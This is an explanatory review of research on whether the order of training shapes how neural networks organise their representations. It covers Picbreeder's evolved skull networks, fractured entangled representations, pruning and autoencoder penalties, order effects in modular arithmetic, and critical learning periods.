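The order of learning probably affects how a network organises what it knows, but the evidence that a good order produces a good organisation comes mostly from a few tiny networks that draw pictures. In the best-known case, two networks draw the same skull. The one that evolved through a long series of simpler pictures is much tidier inside than the one that was trained on the skull directly. The networks also differ in other ways, and no published experiment seems to show how much of the tidiness comes from the order.

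*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that, unlike Elman's two, give almost identical answers, so any difference inside them is not just a difference in performance.

Kumar and colleagues call the bad kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network stores one concept as several separate copies, and entangled if changing one concept disturbs unrelated ones. A model that counted bricks with one mechanism and apples with another would be fractured. If the kind of object also interfered with the total, it would be entangled. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which stores each concept once, reuses it wherever it applies and keeps it separate from unrelated concepts.

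They hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce fractured representations, even when the output is perfect. The "representational optimism" in their title is the opposite belief, that a network which performs better must also be better organised.

### Pictures that people bred

The tidy networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and the software produced a new generation with small random changes. A visitor who liked a result could publish it, and anyone else could start breeding from it. The site as a whole had no goal. Most of the pictures it could produce are meaningless blobs, but people found butterflies, cars, apples and a skull.

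A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) computes each picture one pixel at a time. It takes a constant and the pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Most networks use the same response function in every unit, but a CPPN mixes several, and each tends to produce a certain kind of regularity. A sine function gives repeating stripes. The Gaussian function, 2e^(−x²) − 1, has the same value at x and −x, so it gives left-right symmetry.

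A CPPN's only inputs are positions in the picture, so a researcher can make a complete image of what a hidden unit does by recording its activity at every position. Nobody can do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), the algorithm that changes the networks, uses no gradients. It starts with very small networks, which in Picbreeder had five connections and one hidden unit. At each generation it randomly changes some weights and occasionally adds a connection or a unit. If the visitor picks two parents, NEAT combines them using labels that it attached to each unit and connection when it first added them. The networks therefore grow as the pictures become more complicated.

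### One skull, two networks

Visitors to Picbreeder arrived at the skull image after 74 generations. The network that draws it has 23 units and 57 connections, wired irregularly, with some connections skipping several layers. Kumar and colleagues first kept this wiring, randomised the weights and trained them by gradient descent to draw the skull again, but all three attempts got stuck.

They then converted the network into an ordinary layered one, adding units that pass a value on unchanged wherever a connection had skipped a layer. The converted network performs exactly the same calculation as the original, so they knew its architecture could hold the tidy solution. They replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps, each on all 65,536 pixels of the picture. This time gradient descent succeeded, and the new skull looks the same as the old one.

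In the evolved network, the images of the hidden units have left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final output. The 12 layers before it contain a patchwork of lopsided shapes and fine ripples, many of which don't resemble any part of a skull.

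Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, in which they changed one weight in small steps, kept the others fixed and redrew the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, every sweep distorted the skull in some meaningless way. The researchers chose the most favourable sweeps from each network for the paper, but they also published the full set.

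They found the same contrast with two more pictures. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained version, weights that change the apple's size also alter the stem, and the stem's colour changes with the background.

Few networks mix sines and Gaussians as the trained network did, but Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with ReLU units, a standard type that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through. The hidden units now showed recognisable skulls, but with erratic ripples on top that cancelled out only at the end.

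Another objection is that the trained network's tidy structure might be spread across combinations of units, so that looking at units one by one would miss it. They first tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of units that vary most, and displayed those combinations as images. The images were slightly tidier but still far from the evolved network's. Then they swept a whole column of weights in a random direction, a test that doesn't depend on which combinations one looks at. The evolved network's output still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's still broke down incoherently.

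These checks make it hard to dismiss the difference as an artefact of how the networks are displayed. But Kumar and colleagues judged it by eye, and Kenneth Stanley, one of Kumar's co-authors, conceded in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 316*) that they have no good general measure of fracture and that the networks are minute by modern standards. They argue that a tidy network should generalise better, learn new things with less training and be more creative. The sweeps make this plausible, because learning moves a network through nearby weights, but Kumar and colleagues did not train either network on anything new. A direct test would train both to produce a new image, such as a smiling skull, and compare how many steps each needed.

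### Why symmetry might need to come first

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the order in which features appeared. They traced the skull's ancestors and found that symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, followed by a face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth, and finally the skull. The skull's features therefore built on a network that was already symmetrical. The butterfly developed similarly, gaining symmetry first, then the structure of the wings and finally most of its colour.

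The mathematics of the networks supports this. If a unit's output g is the same on both sides of the picture, then any function f of that output is too:

f(g(x)) = f(g(−x))

Anything NEAT adds later, downstream of a symmetrical unit, will also be symmetrical without having to evolve symmetry separately, unless it also receives x by another route. Some of these additions evidently do, because the skull is not perfectly symmetrical.

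In a simplified example, a picture needs eyes at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. One network computes u = 2e^(−x²) − 1, which is about 0.56 at both places, and draws an eye wherever u is close to 0.56. A second network uses one group of units to draw the left eye and a separate group to draw the right. The pictures are the same, so the loss doesn't favour either network. But changing the 0.56 in the first network to 0.4 moves both eyes outwards, to about x = ±0.6, while changing one weight in the second moves one eye.

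Gradient descent starts at a disadvantage because the random starting weights mix x into nearly every unit of the first layer, so most units treat left and right differently from the first step. Training then only has to make these differences cancel in the final picture. To repair the fracture afterwards, the network would have to merge two working sets of units into one, and a half-finished merger would probably make the picture worse. Kumar and colleagues think this repair may take a great deal of data or computing, if it is possible at all.

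This is a different kind of order from the one in most curriculum experiments, because the whole target changed over the skull's history. The trained network saw all the pixels at every step, so its data had no order. People picked the skull's ancestors because they liked them, not because they were easier versions of a skull, so the ancestors form a curriculum only in hindsight. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) describes them as resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The nearest equivalent in the earlier theory is a staircase function, where each term reuses the one before it.

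What a network learns first can fix a bad structure as well as a good one, as in Elman's exclusive-or example, so the argument does not imply that starting with something simple always helps. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, found that Picbreeder's networks tend to lock in the kinds of variation that people explored during the networks' history. In one picture, single changes affect sensible parts, but the network for another had locked in only a few unhelpful kinds of change, and its descendants were worse.

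### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues extend the argument to language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus requires some arithmetic. If the model's general arithmetic is still poor when it trains on calculus, it may learn a rough version of arithmetic that works only in calculus, and may never merge this with its general arithmetic. Schools avoid this problem by teaching arithmetic years before calculus.

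A network can see two things together in training and still learn one before the other. Networks trained on shuffled data learn simple patterns first, and Liu and colleagues found that language models mostly master the parts of a skill no later than the whole. A model may well be decent at arithmetic before it makes much progress with calculus. But it might not reuse what it learned about arithmetic when it does calculus, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

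Kumar and colleagues' evidence for large models is indirect and now dated. In all three attempts, GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but said that three chickens, two ducks and four geese made ten animals. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but not the words at the same positions in a sentence. Its image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's hand with one.

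Each pair looks like a single skill that the model could use in one context and not in another, though some pairs have simpler explanations. Changing words in a sentence competes with the habit of writing grammatical English, while a list of numbers has no grammar to preserve. Pictures of human hands are also much more common than pictures of apes' hands. And three attempts per question is a small sample.

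GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues presume that it had seen many more examples of simple arithmetic and that the separate procedures had become one. If so, more data fixed the problem without any special order. They add that the fracture might instead remain hidden, as it does in the trained skull, because enough data can make every answer right. That is a fair point, and it means that nobody can tell which happened by asking a model questions.

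Studies of what happens inside models provide stronger evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. It tracked the board using many local rules, some of which applied only when particular squares were occupied. Another study found that Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule about numbers near 40 and 50. These findings support the claim that successful models can be fractured. They don't show that a different order of training would have prevented this, because neither study compared training orders.

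Kumar and colleagues expect more sensible orderings of internet text to help somewhat but not to be a "silver bullet". Nobody could work out by hand the best order for everything a language model reads. They ask, for example, whether it should learn about toasters before ovens. They also suggest that, unlike these models, children can tune out material they aren't ready for, such as calculus, and adults can reorganise old knowledge without new information, as when someone realises that two maps show the same place.

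### What else was different about Picbreeder

The two skull networks differ in more than the order of the pictures. NEAT grew the evolved network from a tiny one, people chose which networks survived, and nobody was aiming for a skull. The trained network had a fixed size and a fixed target from the start.

Woolley and Stanley had tested some of this in 2011. They tried to evolve six Picbreeder pictures again with the same software, replacing the human visitor with a score for how closely each candidate matched the target. They ran the search 20 times for each picture, with a population of 150 instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

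| Target picture | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations needed | Average size when successful | Generations originally | Original size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 19.5 units, 23.4 connections | 1 | 6 units, 5 connections |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 20.3 units, 26.4 connections | 12 | 7 units, 7 connections |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 18 units, 24 connections | 12 | 10 units, 16 connections |
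| Warp | 0 | – | – | 5 | 9 units, 12 connections |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | – | 90 | 25 units, 75 connections |
| Skull | 0 | – | – | 74 | 23 units, 57 connections |

Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target picture. Scoring pictures by their resemblance to the target rewards any small change that makes one part look more like it, so the network builds the picture piece by piece, adding a bit of structure for each piece. The pictures that led people to the eye looked nothing like an eye for at least the first seven generations, so the score would have eliminated them. Woolley and Stanley point out that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have eliminated them even faster.

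The experiment shows that NEAT's growth is not enough to produce compact networks, since both searches grew their networks from small to large and only one gave small solutions. The reason is less clear, because the experiment removed the human visitor and added the target in one step, so the result could be due to either change.

The extra size may also be partly due to how long the networks had been evolving. In the runs that Woolley and Stanley illustrate, the final networks have between 12 and 27 units whichever picture was the target, including in the runs that failed. NEAT had been adding structure for hundreds or thousands of generations, while the original simple pattern came from the first generation, before NEAT had added anything. Size is also only weak evidence of fracture, and Woolley and Stanley did not examine the hidden units or sweep the weights.

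The comparison of 74 generations with 30,000 also slightly overstates Picbreeder's advantage, because the 74 include only the line that led to the skull and leave out all the lines that led elsewhere. Nobody had set out to evolve a skull. Woolley and Stanley say that evolving it again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, and that visitors who arrived with a particular picture in mind often found the site frustrating.

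A growing network can sometimes get close to a fixed target picture. Dean and Cheney, in *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, kept NEAT's growth and the target but tuned each new network's weights by gradient descent, and scored resemblance with a trained vision network instead of comparing pixels. On five pictures, four of them from Picbreeder, the average match rose from 0.44 to 0.62 on a scale where higher is better, and to 0.71 when they also gave the networks extra inputs for fine detail. They didn't measure how well organised the networks were, so whether a target spoils the organisation of a growing network is still open.

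The effect of human taste is harder to separate from the effect of order. Kumar and colleagues note that people tend to find symmetry attractive, so Picbreeder's visitors may have kept symmetrical pictures at every stage, not only at the beginning. The skull's symmetry would then result as much from constant selection as from an early discovery.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replacing the visitors with vision-language models, which can take both pictures and text as input. Their version keeps the growing networks and has no overall target, so the main difference is who chooses the pictures. The human collection scored higher than the models' on most measures of quality and variety. In the basic version, for instance, the models' pictures scored 0.614 for visual variety and the human ones 0.681. Earle and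 colleagues did not examine how the networks were organised, though they now have thousands that would make a good comparison.

Selection could also have produced the good weight sweeps more directly. A sweep changes a weight and checks whether the picture is still a skull. Picbreeder ran nearly the same test at every generation, since NEAT changed some weights at random and visitors looked at the results. A network whose offspring were mostly ruined pictures gave visitors little to choose from, so its line was more likely to die out. Huizinga and colleagues found that more modular and hierarchical networks did tend to have more published descendants. The trained skull never went through this selection, because gradient descent optimised only the picture as it was. Some of the difference in the sweeps may therefore come from 74 rounds of selection and not from learning symmetry first. It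 is unclear how strong this selection is over so few generations.

The trained network also had more connections to adjust. The evolved skull uses 57, but in the layered version gradient descent could change every possible connection between neighbouring layers, and it used nearly all the units. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring, randomised the other weights, and got partly symmetrical hidden units by gradient descent. This suggests that some of the tidiness comes from the wiring. The order of learning may still matter, though, because the wiring is itself a product of the network's history.

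The skull, the butterfly and the apple may not be typical, because they are among the most admired results from a site with about 10,000 published pictures. Huizinga's second picture shows that the same process could produce badly organised networks. A random sample would be more informative. Earle and colleagues used a collection of 9,758 published pictures with their ancestry, so a researcher could check whether networks that acquired symmetry early are tidier than those that acquired it late.

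| Experiment | Did the network grow? | What chose the changes? | Fixed target? | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder's skull | Yes | Human visitors | No | Tidy |
| Kumar and colleagues' trained skull | No | Gradient descent | Yes | Fractured and entangled |
| Woolley and Stanley | Yes | Score for resemblance | Yes | Larger networks, not examined further |
| Dean and Cheney | Yes | Score for resemblance, plus gradient descent | Yes | Not examined |
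| Earle and colleagues | Yes | Vision-language models | No | Not examined |

No two rows differ only in the order of the pictures. Stanley said in the interview that nobody knows which of Picbreeder's ingredients matter, and guessed that there is more than one way to get a unified factored representation. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Stanley co-wrote, reports tidier networks from gradient descent on a fixed target with an added penalty. This suggests that at least some of the improvement doesn't require a special order.

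### The missing experiment

The obvious test is to train a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors in order, from the crescent to the dish to the face, and then on the skull. No one seems to have published such an experiment. It would be easy to run because the networks are tiny and the ancestors are available.

Every condition would use the layered network from Kumar and colleagues, with the same starting weights and the same total number of steps. One copy would train on the ancestors in their historical order, another on the skull alone, and a third on the ancestors in reverse and then the skull. If the first came out tidier than the other two, the difference would be due to order, since none of the networks grows and no person selects anything. A fourth copy could train on all the pictures together, with an extra input to specify which one to draw, to test whether the ancestors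 need to come first or only need to be included.

The result is hard to predict. Symmetrical units would be somewhat protected, because the skull and its later ancestors all need them. But the random starting weights would still mix left and right from the first step, and the network might learn to draw the first symmetrical ancestor as a patchwork too. It would then carry that fractured symmetry forward, and the good order of pictures would have achieved nothing. The tiny starting networks, or the visitors, would then look more important than the order. Even if the order helped, researchers would need to check that the long final phase on the skull had not worn the benefit away, as it does in the one-layer model of Saglietti and colleagues.

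Some evidence suggests that order alone can have a lasting effect on a network of fixed size. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes networks that started from the same weights, trained on two tasks in opposite orders and then trained on the same final data. They ended up behaving much alike, but their representations stayed measurably different. This difference is not evidence that either order produced a better-organised network.

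## Can well-organised representations be reached without a curriculum?

Researchers have trained fairly well-organised networks without easy-to-hard stages by pruning them, penalising irregular activity, or using data with independent parts. But none of the picture-drawing networks clearly matches the evolved skull or butterfly. Most of these experiments also show only that some other pressure helps, which leaves open whether order would help too. Showing that order is unnecessary would require a network trained without it to end up as well organised as one trained with it on the same task.

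### Data with independent parts

The result that comes closest needed no special pressure. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences produced jointly by five hidden processes. At each step every process emits a symbol, but the network sees only one number from 0 to 431 for the combination, which doesn't reveal that there are five processes.

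To predict well, the network has to keep track of the state each process is probably in. Three of the processes have three hidden states each, and because the three probabilities add up to 1, two numbers are enough to store them. The other two processes also need two numbers each. The network could therefore track the processes separately with 5 × 2 = 10 numbers, or track every joint combination with 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Both allow equally good predictions, so the 10-number version has no advantage in loss.

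The transformers learned to represent each process in its own two-dimensional space, nearly at right angles to the others. At the start of training, about 100 directions of activity accounted for 95% of the variation. By the end 11 did, whereas tracking the processes jointly would have needed 135. The main networks had only 120 dimensions, too few for joint tracking, but networks with 480 dimensions behaved much the same.

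Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. A symbol that may be noise is evidence about either all five processes or none, so a predictor's estimates for them become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks' representations still settled at about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With 20% noise they stayed near ten, and with more noise they gradually expanded. Older recurrent networks showed the same tendency less clearly.

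This is good evidence that ordinary training keeps independent things separate. It is weaker evidence about fracture, because the network practised all five parts on every symbol from the first step, and no part reappeared in a different setting, the way arithmetic reappears in calculus. Shai and colleagues also measured what the network's activity contains rather than how the network computes it, and a messy computation could produce tidy activity. Kumar and colleagues' weight sweeps on the skull networks test the computation more directly.

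### Cutting a network down

Do and colleagues got partly symmetrical units by keeping the skull's evolved wiring, and they also looked for a good wiring without help from evolution. They trained a fully connected network on a finished Picbreeder picture, with no stages. Then they repeatedly removed units whose activity maps resembled that of another unit in the same layer and trained the rest further. For the skull, this cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343, and the remaining units had much more symmetrical maps.

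To put a number on the organisation, they changed each non-zero weight in turn by 0.5, redrew the picture, and had a vision-language model compare it with the original. The compositional score is

score = (weights that pass the comparison) / (all non-zero weights)

A network with 343 weights, 62 of which pass, would score 0.18.

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
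| Similarity pruning, Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity pruning, Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity pruning, Muon with more exact updates | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Original Picbreeder network | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The standard methods left the same number of weights, so having few connections isn't enough to produce a well-organised representation. Muon, an optimiser that evens out the directions in which the weights change, also fitted the skull more closely than Adam did. Even so, gradient descent got only part of the way to the evolved solution, with the best pruned networks reaching 29% to 42% of the originals' scores.

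It is not entirely clear what the score measures. In the main text, a weight passes if the altered picture still shows the same object. But Do and colleagues actually asked the model whether the picture had changed meaningfully, such as by a part appearing or disappearing. A weight with no visible effect would pass the first test and fail the second. The originals lead by so much that the ranking probably holds, and it matches how the activity maps look, but the exact values don't mean much.

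The pruning rule is also looser than its name suggests. It counts two units as similar if their similarity exceeds 1 divided by the number of active units in the layer. With 20 active units, that threshold is only 0.05 on a scale where 1 means identical, so the method can delete units that are only faintly alike. Deleting the same number of units at random would show how much the similarity matters.

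The orderly maps also depended on depth. For the skull image, they appeared with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13. Do and colleagues found that pictures that compress poorly tend to need deeper networks, but predicting the depth from compressibility can be off by up to six layers. If only one depth works, finding it can still mean training about a dozen networks.

Their explanation is that tidy solutions make up a tiny share of all the solutions that fit, except at one best size, where the share should approach 100%. But in their own table, the share at that size is 0.26% for a picture with three building blocks and 0.0017% for one with four, so the experiments are more convincing than the theory.

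The same pruning produced no compositional structure when one network had to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to choose between them. This failure is the result that matters most for larger models, because language models have to learn vastly more than three things in one network. However, the three pictures were unrelated, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the network learned a picture together with its own ancestors.

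### Rewarding regular activity

Sheppard and colleagues left the network's size alone and added a penalty to its loss. The penalty comes from an autoencoder, a second network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. They call theirs a unified factored organizer, or UFO. The main network minimises

L = L_task + λ · L_rebuild

where L_rebuild is the autoencoder's average squared error in rebuilding the main network's activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

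In the picture experiments, one version of the autoencoder compresses a hidden unit's complete activity map of 65,536 values to two numbers. A symmetrical or smoothly varying map can be reconstructed fairly well from these, but a patchwork of ripples can't. Sheppard and colleagues rescale every map first, so the main network can't lower the penalty just by making its activity weaker.

The autoencoder could also lower its error by learning to copy the ripples. To discourage this, the training procedure updates the autoencoder only on the quarter of each map that it already rebuilds best. The main network then has to make the rest more regular.

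After 50,000 training steps on the Picbreeder butterfly, the penalised networks had more symmetrical units than an ordinary network and drew almost the same picture. They started from random weights that mixed left and right as usual, and the penalty was zero for the first 1,000 steps. So symmetry doesn't have to come first, as it did in the skull's history, if something keeps rewarding it. This is the best evidence that a network fractured at the start can be repaired.

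The butterfly evidence has weaknesses, however. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the penalised networks drew the insect's small body slightly worse. Sheppard and colleagues judged the maps by eye. The network in their example also had many redundant units, which a unified representation shouldn't have. Weight sweeps would show whether changing one of those units moves both wings or only spoils the picture.

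### A faster route to generalisation

The numerical test used grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises only much later. The task was division modulo 97, in which 5/2 equals 51 because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. There are 9,312 such problems. A two-layer transformer was trained on half of them, in random order, and tested on the other half every 1,000 steps.

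The comparison network used only weight decay, a standard method that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In one typical run, it fitted the training half of the problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve 99% of the other half. The median over eight random starts was 98,000 steps. The most effective penalty, on how the transformer's attention varied from problem to problem, cut the median to 8,000, about twelve times faster. Without weight decay the gap was far larger, 1,255,000 steps against 11,000, although two of the eight penalised runs did not generalise within four million steps.

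Two controls help explain the gain. One kept the autoencoder's random starting weights throughout, and the other let it learn from all the activity instead of only the part it reconstructed best. All figures are speed-ups over weight decay alone.

| What the autoencoder compresses | Learns from its best cases | Never trained | Learns from everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit's activity across problems | 2.0× | 1.1× | 1.2× |
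| One attention link across problems | 12.3× | 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 2.6× |
| A layer's activity on one problem | 3.2× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| A layer's attention on one problem | 7.5× | 3.0× | 2.4× |

Even an untrained autoencoder can make generalisation two or three times faster, so some of the benefit comes just from forcing activity through a narrow channel. The rest seems to depend on learning which patterns are regular.

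The real speedup is probably less than twelvefold. Sheppard and colleagues found the settings for each penalty by trial and error, but gave the comparison network a single strength of weight decay, which they picked because it generalised reliably at around 100,000 steps. They also measured the speedup in training steps, and each step takes more computation when there is a second network to train. The most effective version needs a fixed slot for every possible problem, so it can't work on ordinary text.

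The comparison network is as relevant to the question of order as the penalised one. Its activity also became regular, gradually, over the long stretch when its test score barely moved. It trained on shuffled data without stages or an autoencoder, using only weight decay and long training. In this task, then, a good representation doesn't require a curriculum or a UFO, and the penalty mainly makes it appear sooner.

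Kumar and colleagues had suggested that Picbreeder's open-ended search might be needed for unified representations. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull paper, now offer a solution that "does not require discarding gradient descent". They still think the path a network takes through its possible weights is important, but they no longer assume that it has to come from an open-ended process. They did not try training on a sequence of simpler pictures, so their results don't rule out that this would help too. Training the same network on the butterfly's ancestors, with and without the penalty, would show whether the two methods work better together.

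### AI agents in place of people

Earle and colleagues kept the wandering search but replaced the people with models. They looked inside very few of the resulting networks, but in an appendix they reported weight sweeps on one that draws a skull. It came from runs with a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that otherwise tended to fill its collection with noisy abstract patterns. For the sweeps, the researchers added values between −1 and 1 to each weight and looked at the weights that changed the picture most.

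The skull changed smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but no single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye, as some did in the human-bred network. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary from the Tokyo company where several of the authors work, describes the agents' skull as less fractured than the trained one but less cleanly organised than the human-bred one.

That ranking rests on one cruder skull, judged by eye. Earle and colleagues point out that this skull is a different picture from the trained one, and that it was evolved, while the trained one came from gradient descent on a fixed wiring. If the ranking holds up, a network can probably become moderately well organised without human taste guiding it. But the agents also evolved their skull through a long series of other pictures, in a network that grew, so the result isn't evidence that order doesn't matter.

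The agents also had a loose goal, since their instructions told them to evolve pictures resembling familiar objects, without naming any. They moved in smaller steps than people did. One human line went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while a comparable line from the agents went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and a car. If small steps between related pictures made networks tidy, the agents' networks should be at least as tidy as the human ones. A proper comparison would need many pictures from each collection.

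### Does the sequence itself carry information?

The strongest recent claim that order matters comes from *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), and it does not concern difficulty. LeDoux trained a two-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 9,973, using 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. Four networks started from the same weights and were trained on the same pairs equally often, with only the order differing.

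| Order of the pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorted so that the first number rises in steps of 99, same order every epoch | 99.5% on new pairs at epoch 487 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 659 |
| Fresh shuffle every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer, same order every epoch | 0.01%, which is chance |

LeDoux's explanation is that training on batch A moves the weights from which batch B starts, so that the gradient for B is approximately

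∇L_B − η · H_B · ∇L_A

where η is the learning rate and H_B, the Hessian, describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. Take a single weight at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and the losses (w − 1)²/2 for A and 3(w − 2)²/2 for B. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.67, and training on B and then A takes it to 0.64. With a fresh shuffle every epoch, such differences point in random directions and largely cancel. When the same order repeats, they can add up.

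The order of training clearly shaped the solution the networks learned. A network can solve modular addition by placing the numbers around circles, and the frequency of each circle is how many times the numbers wind around it. With the steps of 99, the network settled on a frequency of 101 within three epochs from all six random starts that LeDoux tried. Winding 101 times puts numbers that are 99 apart almost on top of each other, because 99 × 101 is 9,999, just 26 more than the modulus, 9,973.

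But a fixed order also fixes which pairs share a batch, and that alone could explain the result. Each first number appears in about 30 of the training pairs, and a batch holds 256. A batch in the sorted run therefore contains eight or nine different first numbers, mostly spaced 99 apart, so the pattern is already present within each batch. A run that kept the batches intact but shuffled their order every epoch would test whether the sequence matters too.

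The learning rate is a second problem. All four networks used the same schedule with a version of Adam, but the two successful networks took steps about 1.7 and 2.4 times as large, relative to the size of the gradient, as the shuffled one. Weber and colleagues found that this kind of difference can be mistaken for a benefit of order, so a shuffled network with a higher learning rate might have generalised too. LeDoux also ran the fresh shuffle from only one random start, which preliminary runs had shown to be typical for the sorted order. The fixed random order succeeded from all six starts and the sorted order from five.

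Fixed order made the delay between fitting and generalising much shorter but did not eliminate it, although LeDoux describes it as doing so. By about epoch 140, the sorted network got 90% of its training pairs right but still fewer than 5% of new pairs. The shuffled network had not generalised after 5,000 epochs. With a smaller modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs to train on, the shuffled network also generalised, and a fixed order was only about 20% faster in a single run.

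The sorted network's representations of numbers were also better organised than the shuffled network's, but only the sorted network had solved the task by then. Elman's comparison of two grammar networks has the same problem. LeDoux also acknowledges that modular addition is unusually well suited to this method, since almost any repeated order contains some frequency that the network can use. The experiment probably shows that a repeated order, or repeated batches, can change which solution a network finds. It doesn't support putting easy examples first, because none of the four orders did that.

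### Colours in stages

An informal experiment tested staged data directly, and the stages mostly did harm. Researchers trained a small autoencoder to reproduce colours, with penalties meant to arrange its internal space like a colour wheel. They began with six pure colours (red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta), then added the remaining hues, and finally the darker and paler shades. The first six were supposed to hold the wheel in place while the others filled the gaps.

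About a quarter of the runs ended with a crumpled space in which the colours were out of order. The damage happened in the first stage, when the network trained on only six colours. Six colours give little information about how to arrange the rest, and the researchers suspected that the network used its spare capacity in ways that later clashed with the full range. When they trained on all the colours from the start, the space formed a smooth sphere every time.

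The comparison wasn't clean, because the penalties changed along with the stages. One of the earlier penalties pushed colours apart in a way that conflicted with another, and the combined loss rose from about 1 to nearly 10,000 at one point. That conflict may have caused some of the trouble. The first stage was also unrepresentative because it left out black and white, and its six saturated colours aren't obviously easier to reproduce than six others. Keeping the penalties the same and changing only the stages would show how much of the harm came from the order.

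## Can early training leave effects that later training does not undo?

Early training can leave lasting effects, and the evidence for lasting harm is stronger than the evidence for lasting benefit. Networks that start on blurred images, or on half of their data, often end up less accurate than networks trained on all the data, unblurred, from the start. Networks that start on images imitating a baby's eyesight end up better at recognising shapes and damaged pictures, but it is often unclear how much of that gain comes from the order. If later training always erased the effects of early training, as it does in the one-layer model of Saglietti and colleagues, order could speed up learning but not change the network's final representation.

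### Blurred images and critical periods

A critical period is a stretch of early life in which a lack of normal experience does permanent damage. Kittens that cannot use one eye during this period may never see properly with it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in neural networks by imitating a cataract. They shrank each 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroys the fine detail. They trained a network on these blurred pictures for some number of epochs, then on the sharp originals for 160 more. The control network trained only on the sharp originals, for 160 epochs.

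When the blurred phase lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy fell severely, and at worst the network made three times as many errors as the control. A 40-epoch period of blur reduced accuracy most around epoch 30, when the network was improving fastest, and little or not at all later in training. LeDoux expects each feature to have its own critical period, whenever in training that feature forms, but tested this only on a network that learns a single representation.

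A shrinking learning rate could produce the same pattern, because a network that gets sharp images late in training would then make only small weight updates. Achille and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a constant rate and still found a critical period, though a longer one. They also found one with Adam, a ResNet-18 and handwritten digits. Adding layers made the damage worse.

Turning the pictures upside down or swapping the class labels early in training had no lasting effect. Replacing the pictures with random noise did some damage, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise teaches the network nothing about images, while blur wrongly teaches it that images have no fine detail.

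### Why the damage can last

Achille and colleagues explain the critical period by measuring how strongly a network's answers depend on its weights. Their measure, the trace of the Fisher information, is

tr(F) = E[ ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖² ]

where p_w(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to label y for image x. E averages over the images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A weight that hardly affects the predictions adds almost nothing to the total.

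The total strength of the network's connections rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving slowly. The network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell with this total. In a network trained normally, the strongest connections were in the middle layers. After a blurred start they were in the top layer, probably because the network had to memorise labels for pictures it could not tell apart. The strength moved back to the middle layers only if sharp pictures were introduced early enough.

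The fall in the total is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure also drops when a network becomes confident. For a single weight that decides between two classes, with an input of 1, the measure equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to one of the classes. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, even though the weight may be as easy to change as before. Growing confidence is a less likely explanation for the shift between layers.

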